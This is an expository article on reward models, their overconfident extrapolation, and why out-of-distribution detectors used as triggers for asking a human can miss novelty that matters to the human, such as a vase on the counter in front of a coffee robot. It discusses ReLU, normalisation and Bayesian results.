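# Confident extrapolation in reward models and the novelty that detectors miss

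## When a learning agent asks a human, and what counts as new

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to score how good a situation or a response to a request is. A second system, the agent, learns to act in ways that score well, using the score in place of a person's judgement. This approach suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a helpful answer or a well-run kitchen. But no collection of judgements covers every situation, and the agent will eventually encounter one that was left out. A common proposal is that the agent should then stop and ask a person, which it can do only if it detects that the situation is new.

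An example from Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda written at UC Berkeley, shows why asking a human may be the only option. A robot learns to make coffee on counters that are always clear, then finds a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training data are consistent with all three. Adding vases to the data would fix this one case, but Plaut argues that no training set can cover every situation, especially since the world keeps changing after training ends. Constant human supervision would catch the error, but it takes more labour with every robot, and the delays may be too long. Plaut therefore favours "agent-requested supervision", in which the agent recognises that it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, asks for help, and does something harmless until help arrives.

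### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. A person looks at two responses, or two recordings of a robot at work, and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) is the score of item a, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons, which is small when the network scores the chosen item well above the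 rejected one.

For text, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small linear layer that computes a single score from its final hidden state. That state is the list of numbers that the network's last layer produces from the text. Such internal numbers are called a representation, or features. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies the same formula to pairs of trajectories, which are stretches of an agent's behaviour, so the model works for robots as well as chatbots.

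*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, so using the model doesn't require believing that human values are a single number. According to the paper, the make-up of the comparison data determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

Suppose the coffee robot's reward has two terms, r = speed + c × broken, where "broken" is 1 if a vase breaks and 0 otherwise. No vase appeared in training, so "broken" was 0 on both sides of every comparison. The term therefore cancels out of every gap r(a) − r(b), and the loss is the same whether c is −10, 0 or +10, which are Plaut's three possibilities. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight according to its effect on the loss, so c keeps its initial value.

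Suppose it started near zero, and the quick route through the vase scores 2 points higher for speed than the careful route around it. The reward model then prefers breaking the vase with 88% confidence. Confidence means the probability a model gives to its preferred answer or, for a reward model, to the response it prefers of two. The formula doesn't account for how much evidence supports a score, so a gap of 2 gives 88% whether the model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or the scene is unlike any in its training data.

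Low confidence is also ambiguous. A probability near 50% may mean that people disagree about the two options, which more data will not change. Or it may reflect epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited data. Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training a group of networks, called an ensemble, separately on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Their predictions about the vase would differ if the networks began with very different values of c, but if all of them began near zero, their predictions would be similar, and all would be wrong if the owner loves the vase.

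A model's confidence should also match its accuracy, a property called calibration. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input. Its confidence is then useless for telling good predictions from bad. Calibration also depends on the dataset, so a model that is well calibrated on clear counters may be poorly calibrated on counters with vases.

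### The rule for asking

A query trigger is the rule that decides when the agent asks. Its usual form is a threshold:

ask the human if s(x) < τ

A detector gives each input x a familiarity score s(x), which is higher when x is more like the training data, and τ is the threshold. In some papers, higher scores mean less familiar inputs. The score can be the model's confidence, how close the input's features are to those of the training examples, or how much the members of an ensemble agree. With one of the triggers that Plaut and colleagues tried in the video game CoinRun, the agent asks for help when the largest probability in its output falls below a threshold.

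The rule requires choosing a measure of distance and a threshold. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) list these as separate difficulties in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and note that an input may be close to the others in raw pixels but far from them in a network's learned representation. An input can also be far from the others in pixels but close to them in the representation, which is more worrying for the vase.

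The idea of attaching such a trigger to a reward model goes back at least to 2018. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed that a user train a reward model by giving feedback while an agent learns to maximise the resulting reward. They wanted the reward model to be accurate on states the agent had never visited, both to draw it towards good ones and to keep it away from bad ones. They saw no principled way to ensure this, so they suggested either detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data until it covered every relevant case. They acknowledged that the first option could not handle unfamiliar states reliably without better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

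Later theory gives the proposal some support. Plaut reports a proof, with coauthors, that an agent can do nearly as well as its human mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The result depends heavily on two conditions. What the agent learns in one state must transfer to similar states, and the agent must be able to compute similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. What counts as similar depends on the encoding. Plaut gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treated size as one smooth dimension would treat the two spots as similar despite their very different risks.

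### A new colour and a new vase

Most machine learning terms for newness come from image classification. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Far OOD inputs are unlike the training data in almost every respect, while near OOD inputs resemble it closely but differ in something that matters. For the coffee robot, a motorway is far OOD, and the usual counter with a vase on it is near OOD.

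*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, uses networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its near OOD sets contain photographs of other classes, and its far OOD sets include handwritten digits and surface textures. Even the near sets can be easier than real cases. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes a harder "adjacent" test, in which the familiar and unfamiliar pictures may show the same face with different expressions.

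Inputs can differ from the training data in kind as well as in distance. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct label or judgement stays the same. Under semantic shift, the inputs contain something that the training labels did not cover, such as a new class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent and illustrates them with a vision system that has never seen a bicycle. Encountering a bicycle is semantic shift, while working at night among familiar objects is covariate shift. The classifier should still recognise familiar objects in the dark, but it should flag the bicycle as unfamiliar. *COOkeD* (2025) accordingly counts inputs with only covariate shift as in-distribution. In practice, detectors separate the two poorly, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that they rely mostly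 on covariate shift.

If the robot trained only at white counters and now faces a purple one, every pixel of the work surface has changed. Asking about it would still waste the owner's time, because the color doesn't affect the owner's view of what makes good coffee. The vase may change far fewer pixels, but it changes what the owner would say about sweeping an arm across the counter. A detector that measured visual change would wrongly rank the purple counter above the vase.

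The textbook terms fit a reward model only loosely, since it has no classes for a vase to fall outside. The formal definition of covariate shift is not much help either. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Read literally, that includes the vase, because the owner always cared about vases, even though no one had asked. A better name for the vase is reward-relevant novelty, which means a new feature that the human's judgement depends on and whose effect on that judgement can't be determined from the training data. The purple counter, by contrast, is new but not reward-relevant.

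How cautious an agent should be about changes in appearance alone depends partly on its purpose. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) suggests defining the task as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". On that view, a medical classifier or an agent trained for a single game may reasonably refuse anything that departs from its training conditions. A coffee robot that did the same would ask for help over irrelevant changes, such as new wallpaper.

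### Measuring a detector

Two measures are the most common in the literature. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a detector ranks a random out-of-distribution input as less familiar than a random in-distribution one. For example, a detector might give three familiar kitchens familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two new kitchens scores of 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a familiar kitchen with a new one, and the familiar kitchen scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

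FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Suppose 190 of 200 familiar kitchens score at or above the threshold τ, and so do 15 of 50 new ones. The FPR@95 is then 15/50, or 30%. The robot carries on without asking in those 15 new kitchens, and it asks unnecessarily in the ten familiar ones that score below τ. *In or Out?* (2023) defines both measures in this direction. Other papers reverse it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, fixes the share of anomalies caught at 95% and counts false alarms. It also notes that a deployed detector works at a single threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all of them.

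A detector with a high AUROC can still miss some novel inputs badly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still assigned very low uncertainty to some of the clothing pictures.

The mix of examples in the test set matters at least as much. A test set might contain 90 new kitchens with purple counters, which all score below every familiar kitchen, and ten with a vase on a white counter, which score like familiar ones. The detector would have a respectable AUROC of 95% and FPR@95 of about 9.5%, but the robot would ask about every purple counter and only one vase in twenty.

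Even a perfect detector would measure something slightly different from what the owner cares about. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible score for OOD detection is the input's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. This score doesn't account for how bad a wrong prediction would be. They contrast it with regret, the part of a model's error that comes from not knowing the true relation between inputs and outcomes, which a human's answer could reduce. When they compared fourteen methods on datasets with repeated human labels, the two criteria ranked the methods differently, and some pairs of methods swapped places.

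### Why the question may never come

The pieces combine into an argument that an agent with a trigger of this kind will sometimes fail to ask when it should.

1. The agent asks only when its trigger fires.
2. The trigger is a function of the network's outputs or features.
3. Training keeps mainly the information that predicted reward on the training data.
4. Some changes that matter to the human lie in what training dropped, or land where the network is confident anyway.

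So, faced with such a change, the agent does not ask.

The first two premises describe the common design, in which the network that may be mistaken also supplies the evidence that it is facing something new. A designer could instead have a person watch the robot all day, or give the robot a fixed rule to ask before touching any object it did not put on the counter itself.

The third claim is empirical. It held for the two-term reward above, where the weight on broken vases received no training signal, but a deep network may retain a lot of information that never helped it predict anything. Reward models built on language models start with an advantage, because they learned their features from enormous amounts of text, including plenty about broken vases and how people feel about them, before seeing any comparisons. How much of this information survives training on preferences has to be measured.

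The fourth premise is also empirical, and its two halves fail in different ways. If a counter with a vase has the same features as a clear one, every score computed from those features is also the same, so no formula for s(x) can distinguish them. If the features still represent the vase but the score happens to be high, a better formula might detect it. This second failure does not require the third premise, because a network can represent a vase in full detail and still be 88% confident about driving an arm through it.

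The agent may also ask about an important change by luck. A vase casts a shadow and hides part of the counter, and a detector that responds to shadows may prompt a question for the wrong reason. The owner would still see the vase when looking over. The argument therefore shows at most that some important changes will pass without a question, not how many.

Setting the threshold τ high enough makes the robot ask about everything, including the vase, but so many questions would try the owner's patience. If the two scenes have identical features, any threshold high enough to make the robot ask about the vase also makes it ask the same question about the clear counter every morning.

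## High confidence far from the training data

A trigger based on a network's own confidence works only if confidence falls as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence eventually climbs towards 100% in classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common kind of network. A ReLU computes max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

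### Why the network becomes linear

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies the ReLU to every number that results. For any given input, each unit is therefore either on (passing its number along) or off (giving zero). While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the ReLUs only multiply some numbers by one and the rest by zero. The whole network then reduces to a single matrix and a single list of constants:

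f(x) = Vx + a

V and a depend on x only through the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. A fully connected network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Its sides are flat, and at each side some unit switches on or off. Networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and max pooling are also piecewise linear.

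Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The scaled inputs αx trace a ray from the origin through x and out past the data. The ray can't return to a region it has left, because the straight line between the two visits would have stayed inside the region all along. With finitely many regions to cross, the ray must enter a last one and remain there. From that point on, the output for class k is

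f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the k-th row of V. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, depends only on such margins, so it gives the leading class a probability that tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix V have two identical rows. Then, for almost every x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as the scale α grows. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly, and these have zero volume. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. Identical rows would mean that two class outputs change in exactly the same way throughout a region, which is hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

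Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all the outputs by a constant, only moves the problem to a larger α. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, since these inputs have high confidence. The problem comes from the architecture, and a radial basis function network avoids it. Each of that network's outputs is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and the bumps fade with distance. Far from the training data, all the outputs are close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probability.

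### What bounded inputs change

The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness is usually limited to the range from 0 to 1. They measured how much they had to scale up random noise before their networks' confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They then clipped the scaled noise to the valid brightness range. Each of their four normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images.

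The networks were less confident on noise images made without this scaling. The digit network's average confidence was 46% on these images, compared with 99% on real digits, while the CIFAR-10 network's was 82.5%, compared with 95% on real photographs. So when inputs stay within a bounded range, confidence is no longer guaranteed to approach 1, but it can still be high.

A robot's camera images are bounded in this way, but its other measurements, such as speeds, forces and distances, can go well beyond anything in the training data.

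### The same argument for reward

Hein and colleagues proved their result for classifiers, but a short derivation extends it to reward models. A ReLU reward model r is also piecewise linear. If two items a and b are both scaled by t, each eventually stays in one linear region as t grows. Its score there is a straight line in t, so the gap r(ta) − r(tb) is too. The Bradley–Terry probability is a two-class softmax over the two rewards, so preference confidence tends to 1 for almost every pair, unless the reward is flat in both final regions.

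Suppose the gap grows as 0.5t. Confidence is then 0.73 at t = 2, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. An agent that asks a person whenever its confidence is below 0.9 would stop asking once t passed about 4.4, even though every step takes it further from anything a person has judged.

An agent that maximises reward also has a reason to move far from the training data. If the owner compared arm speeds between 0.2 and 1 metre per second and preferred the faster ones, a reward model that continues the trend gives 5 metres per second an even higher score, even though the coffee would spill. Small networks do continue trends this way. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the networks typically continued the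 slope the data had at the edge.

### Networks with normalisation layers

Many current networks, including the transformers behind most language models, also use layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean from a layer's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation, so the size of the output is limited however large the input was.

Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalisation step anywhere in a network keeps its average output bounded as it extrapolates, for every training set. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output grow without limit. The proof covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence, and averages over random starting weights. In their small experiments, the normalised networks' outputs levelled off soon after the inputs left the range of the training data.

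Predictions that level off far from the training data can improve accuracy. In one test, networks trained on small proteins had to predict a structural property of larger ones. The networks with normalisation explained 50% of the variance in the larger proteins and the plain network explained 31%, though all of them scored about 60% on small proteins. A bounded prediction can still be wrong, since in some problems the trend continues.

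The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation keeps a classifier's outputs bounded, so its confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the outputs, because it rescales using statistics from the training data.

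Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, showed that the bound on a transformer's output comes from a final normalisation just before the output. Normalisation inside the blocks is not enough, because residual connections add each block's input to its output and so let a large number pass around it. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers to read example points from a polynomial with coefficients between −1 and 1 and predict its value at a new point. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in that range, 0.62 when the range was three times as wide and 27 when it was ten times as wide. Far enough outside the training range, the predictions stayed at fixed limits whatever examples the prompt contained.

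Removing the final normalisation and retraining did not help, and the error at ten times the range was 36. The bound was therefore not preventing the models from applying a correct rule they had learned. These were small models on synthetic problems, but the bound holds for a transformer of any size that has a final normalisation.

Normalisation limits a reward model's confidence, but the limit can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the final hidden state has 4,096 numbers and normalisation limits its length to √4096 = 64. If the weights that turn it into a score have length 0.1, scores lie between −6.4 and 6.4. The largest possible gap between two scores is then 12.8, which gives a confidence of 0.999997. Confidence can no longer get arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still exceed any threshold a designer would choose. Measurements are needed to find out how confident language reward models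 are in practice.

### Reversion to a constant guess

In many experiments, confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move towards a single constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, it is the average of the training values.

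The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, the much larger photo collection ImageNet, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, and Amazon reviews. The test inputs differed from the training data through blur or other corruption, a change of style from photographs to sketches, or a change in the people or subtypes represented. To measure how different each test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not distinguish the two, and a score of 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the constant guess. This held for image and text networks and for all three training losses tested.

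One of those losses trained the network to predict a value and its margin of error. The predicted margin grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the pattern can't be that all outputs shrink towards zero.

In Kang and colleagues' proposed explanation, each layer's weight matrix after training responds mainly to the small set of directions that the training examples' features occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens with each layer until the output comes mostly from the biases. When the researchers fed zeros into a late layer, so that only the biases contributed, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. They saw similar trends in networks with batch or layer normalisation.

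They also report exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than real digits did, and the classifier's predictions for them were further from the constant guess. For a network that predicts age from a face, blur moved predictions towards the average, but speckled "impulse" noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. The authors suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

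The evidence also has limits. In all these tests, the correct answer depended on the input in the same way as in training, so the tests mostly concern changed appearance. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only test examples that the model had misclassified, to enlarge the shift. Misclassified examples tend to have lower confidence anyway, so that dataset is weaker support. The researchers also note that their measure of difference can mislead, because a test set of only one familiar kind of training example would look very different from the training data as a whole.

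Reversion and the ReLU theorem are compatible. The theorem applies when an input grows larger in a fixed direction, whereas blurring an image or redrawing it as a sketch changes the direction and leaves the size roughly the same. If the network passes on only a tenth of the usual signal in an unfamiliar direction, the gap in the earlier example grows as 0.05t. Confidence is then 0.52 at t = 2 and 0.62 at t = 10, which looks like reversion, but it still reaches 0.993 at t = 100. In a related analysis of very wide ReLU networks with many input dimensions, Ziomek and colleagues find that predictions stay nearly constant over a large region of moderate-sized inputs, most of which may be unlike the training data.

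For language models, the constant may depend on the answers attached to finetuning examples that were unfamiliar to the model before this further training. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compares models whose finetuning differed only in those answers. As test questions became less familiar, one model's predictions approached an even spread over the possible answers, while another's approached an even split between options B and C. The experiments included models trained to predict rewards. If this holds generally, a developer could set the constant by choosing how to label the unfamiliar examples.

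### When each pattern leads to a question

Kang and colleagues did not test reward models trained on comparisons, so the following is a derivation. If the scores of two unfamiliar responses both revert to the same value, the gap between them is zero and the model's confidence is 50%. A trigger that fires when confidence falls below some threshold above 50% will then fire, so reversion helps this kind of trigger.

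Reverting to the average score is less helpful when one of the options is familiar. Suppose the unfamiliar option reverts to the average and the familiar one is 3 points above it. The model favors the familiar option with 95% confidence, and the agent chooses it. If the familiar option is 3 points below average, the model favors the unfamiliar one with the same confidence. The agent then chooses the unfamiliar option without asking, because the familiar one was poor.

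When scores revert to the average, a single strange state cannot be detected by a tie, because there is no second state to compare it with. Checking its score doesn't help either. If familiar states score 1 on average and mostly lie between −3 and 5, the strange state also scores 1. When scores grow linearly instead, preference confidence is high, but a simple check on the score would catch a state that scores 40, which is plainly outside the usual range. A designer who does not know which pattern to expect would need to check both preference confidence and the score.

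When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it does not favour the average. The reward predicted for a single unfamiliar state may therefore revert to some other value, which could be high.

Kang and colleagues used reversion to make an agent cautious. The agent could name one of ten classes or abstain, earning +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing at random therefore earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. On strange inputs, a network trained to predict these rewards should drift towards predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the agent should abstain. On four datasets, the agent abstained more often as the inputs became stranger, and it earned more than an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained.

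The benefit depends on the rewards. If the reward for a wrong answer were −0.1, the average for naming a class would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01, just above the reward for abstaining, and the same network would guess. The coffee robot could easily have the same problem. If most of the actions in its training data were fine, their average reward is good, and the robot would carry on if its reward predictions reverted to that average.

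### Repairs for far inputs

The most direct fix is to train the network to have low confidence on inputs that are certainly not real data. Hein and colleagues mixed noise images into training and penalised confidence on them. In a stronger version, they first searched near each noise image for one that raised the network's confidence, and applied the penalty to that image. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the level of a random guess among ten classes. When they searched for noise that would make the trained network confident, confidence was still 98.5% with the simpler method, but 11% with the stronger one.

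This repair isn't guaranteed to work, because the network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. Scaling the noise further brought high confidence back. The repair also did little for nearer inputs. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes, average confidence was 76.4% both before and after the stronger training, and FPR@95 fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%.

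A Bayesian approach changes the prediction instead. It replaces the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights, and averages the predictions across it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that treating only the last layer this way is enough to keep far-away confidence below 1 in a two-class problem. If the gap between the two classes has mean m and variance v, the averaged confidence is approximately

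σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

Along a ray, the mean grows in proportion to t and the variance in proportion to t², so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation approaches a constant. That constant depends on the spread of the weights and may be far from zero, so confidence can stay high. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, therefore added a source of uncertainty whose variance grows as t³. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, and confidence falls to the level of a random guess.

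The formula gives the following confidences for the earlier reward gap of 0.5t, with variances chosen for illustration:

| Variance of the gap | t = 2 | t = 10 | t = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.25t² (Bayesian last layer) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| t³ (added uncertainty) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With a smaller variance of 0.01t², the limit in the second row would be 0.9997, which is below 1 but useless for a trigger.

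Something similar happened in one experiment in the "just a bit" paper. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the Bayesian last layer reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but a ten-class digit network stayed at 99.9%. The digit network's AUROC was 9.6%, which means the detector usually ranked the noise as more familiar than real digits. Gains were small on less distant inputs, with the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC against house numbers rising from 95.8% to 96.4%. The t³ term is designed to be negligible near the training data so that it preserves good predictions, but in its basic form it also doesn't correct bad predictions there.

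Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, guarantee that a classifier has low confidence far from its training data. They fit one density model to the training images and a broader one to a large collection of other images. Where the broader model assigns much higher density, the final prediction approaches an even spread over the classes. Beyond a distance that can be calculated from the two models, no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/M, where M is the number of classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the limit is 11%.

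The distance is measured between pixel values, adjusted for how they vary in the training images. A vase on a white counter changes only some of the pixels, so the scene may well be closer to the training images than the distance at which the guarantee begins, and the classifier can then be as confident as before.

Rashid and colleagues added an extra class that stands for "none of the above". An ordinary class output is a weighted sum of the network's features, while the extra one is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights. When the features are large, their squares are much larger, so the extra class has the largest output. They proved that, for any network, no original class's probability can approach 1 as inputs move ever farther from the training data. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, they also proved that the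 extra class becomes the most probable in almost every direction. On noise scaled up 10,000 times, FPR@95 was 0% for all five training sets, compared with 99.4% or more for ordinary networks.

This guarantee depends on the size of the features, and a vase on the usual counter might not make them larger. On more realistic test images, the method accepted an average of 26% of unfamiliar inputs as familiar when trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 77% for an ordinary network. Most of that improvement seems to come from training the extra class on 300,000 assorted images, since an extra class trained on outliers in the same way but without the squared features accepted 27.5%.

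## High confidence on new inputs that resemble known ones

A network can be confident about a new object even when the input isn't extreme, because the object only has to fit one known label much better than the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a network's outputs confuse label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label is right, with doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution.

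### Which label fits, and where the input came from

When a network trained only to tell cars from trucks gives "truck" a probability of 99%, that probability is conditional on the picture showing one or the other. In the notation of *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the network estimates p(truck | x, in), the probability of the label given the image x and that x came from the training distribution. A detector needs p(in | x), the probability that x came from that distribution. Ordinary training uses only pictures of cars and trucks, so the network can't learn p(in | x) from it.

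An input's familiarity and the network's confidence in its label can vary independently. A plain photograph of a truck is familiar and easy to label. A photograph of a car parked beside a truck is just as familiar, but both labels fit, so confidence is near 50% and a trigger based on low confidence would fire needlessly. A tractor is new, and if the network gives both labels similar probabilities, the trigger will fire when it should. But a new object may instead match the features the network uses to recognise trucks and none of those it uses to recognise cars. The network would then confidently label it a truck, and the trigger would not fire.

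Li and colleagues produced this last case by training a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and trucks. When they showed it dogs, it classified many of them as trucks with very high confidence. Its confidence scores for dogs and real trucks had almost the same distribution, so no threshold could separate the two. The example is extreme because a two-class network has little to learn, but a reward model's preference is also a choice between two options. In the vase example, the 88% confidence came entirely from the difference in speed.

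### The softmax and energy scores

A classifier computes a number f_k(x) for each class k, called a logit. The oldest familiarity score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the model's confidence:

s_softmax(x) = max_k e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x))

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using a classifier's confidence to detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. With a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 93% for telling correct answers from mistakes and 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, even though confidence on the scenes averaged 72%. Inputs closer to the training data were harder to detect. With a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for telling newspaper text from tweets was 80%. For weblogs, which are closer in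 style to newspapers, it was only 61%, and confidence averaged 93%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement that uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

s_energy(x) = log Σ_j e^(f_j(x))

This is the negative of the quantity they call energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input. It is close to the largest logit unless several logits are nearly equal. The following logits are invented to show how the two scores differ:

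| Input | Logits for car, truck and bus | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: a truck | 2, 10, 1 | 99.95% | 10.0 |
| Ambiguous: a car beside a truck | 10, 10, 1 | 50.0% | 10.7 |
| New: an object slightly like a truck | −4, 4, −5 | 99.95% | 4.0 |

An agent that asks when the softmax score is below 90% would ask about the car beside the truck and ignore the new object. If it asked when the energy score was below 8 instead, it would ask only about the new object, which is what its owner wants. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real images. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, switching to the energy score cut a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%.

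However, ordinary training doesn't guarantee this improvement. Subtracting 6 from every logit in the first row gives the third row and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for both rows and doesn't determine the energy score. Trained networks often produce larger logits for familiar inputs, but a dog with the logits 2, 10 and 1 would get the same energy score as the truck.

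Developers can tie the energy score to p(in | x) by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs too. Suppose they push the energy of familiar inputs down to a target m_in and the energy of the outliers up to a target m_out. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that the ideal energy score is then

s_energy(x) = (m_out − m_in) · p(in | x) − m_out

which rises in a straight line with the probability that the input is familiar. With this kind of training, Liu and colleagues' average FPR@95 fell to 3.3%, on test sets of scenes, textures and house numbers. But p(in | x) here compares the training data only with the outliers that the developers supplied, so the result promises little about a new object that resembles the familiar data more than it resembles those outliers.

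The energy score also transfers badly to reward models. For a pair of options it would be log(e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))), which is close to the higher of the two rewards. A low score would mean that both options have low predicted rewards, and a new option with a high predicted reward would pass as familiar.

### Confident about stripes, unsure about familiar photographs

Li and colleagues tested both scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They also tested the largest logit and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of other classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). Average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the softmax score and over 60% for each of the other scores. A very large vision transformer, pre-trained on images from across the internet, did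 better than most of the networks, but its softmax score still misclassified 56% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar.

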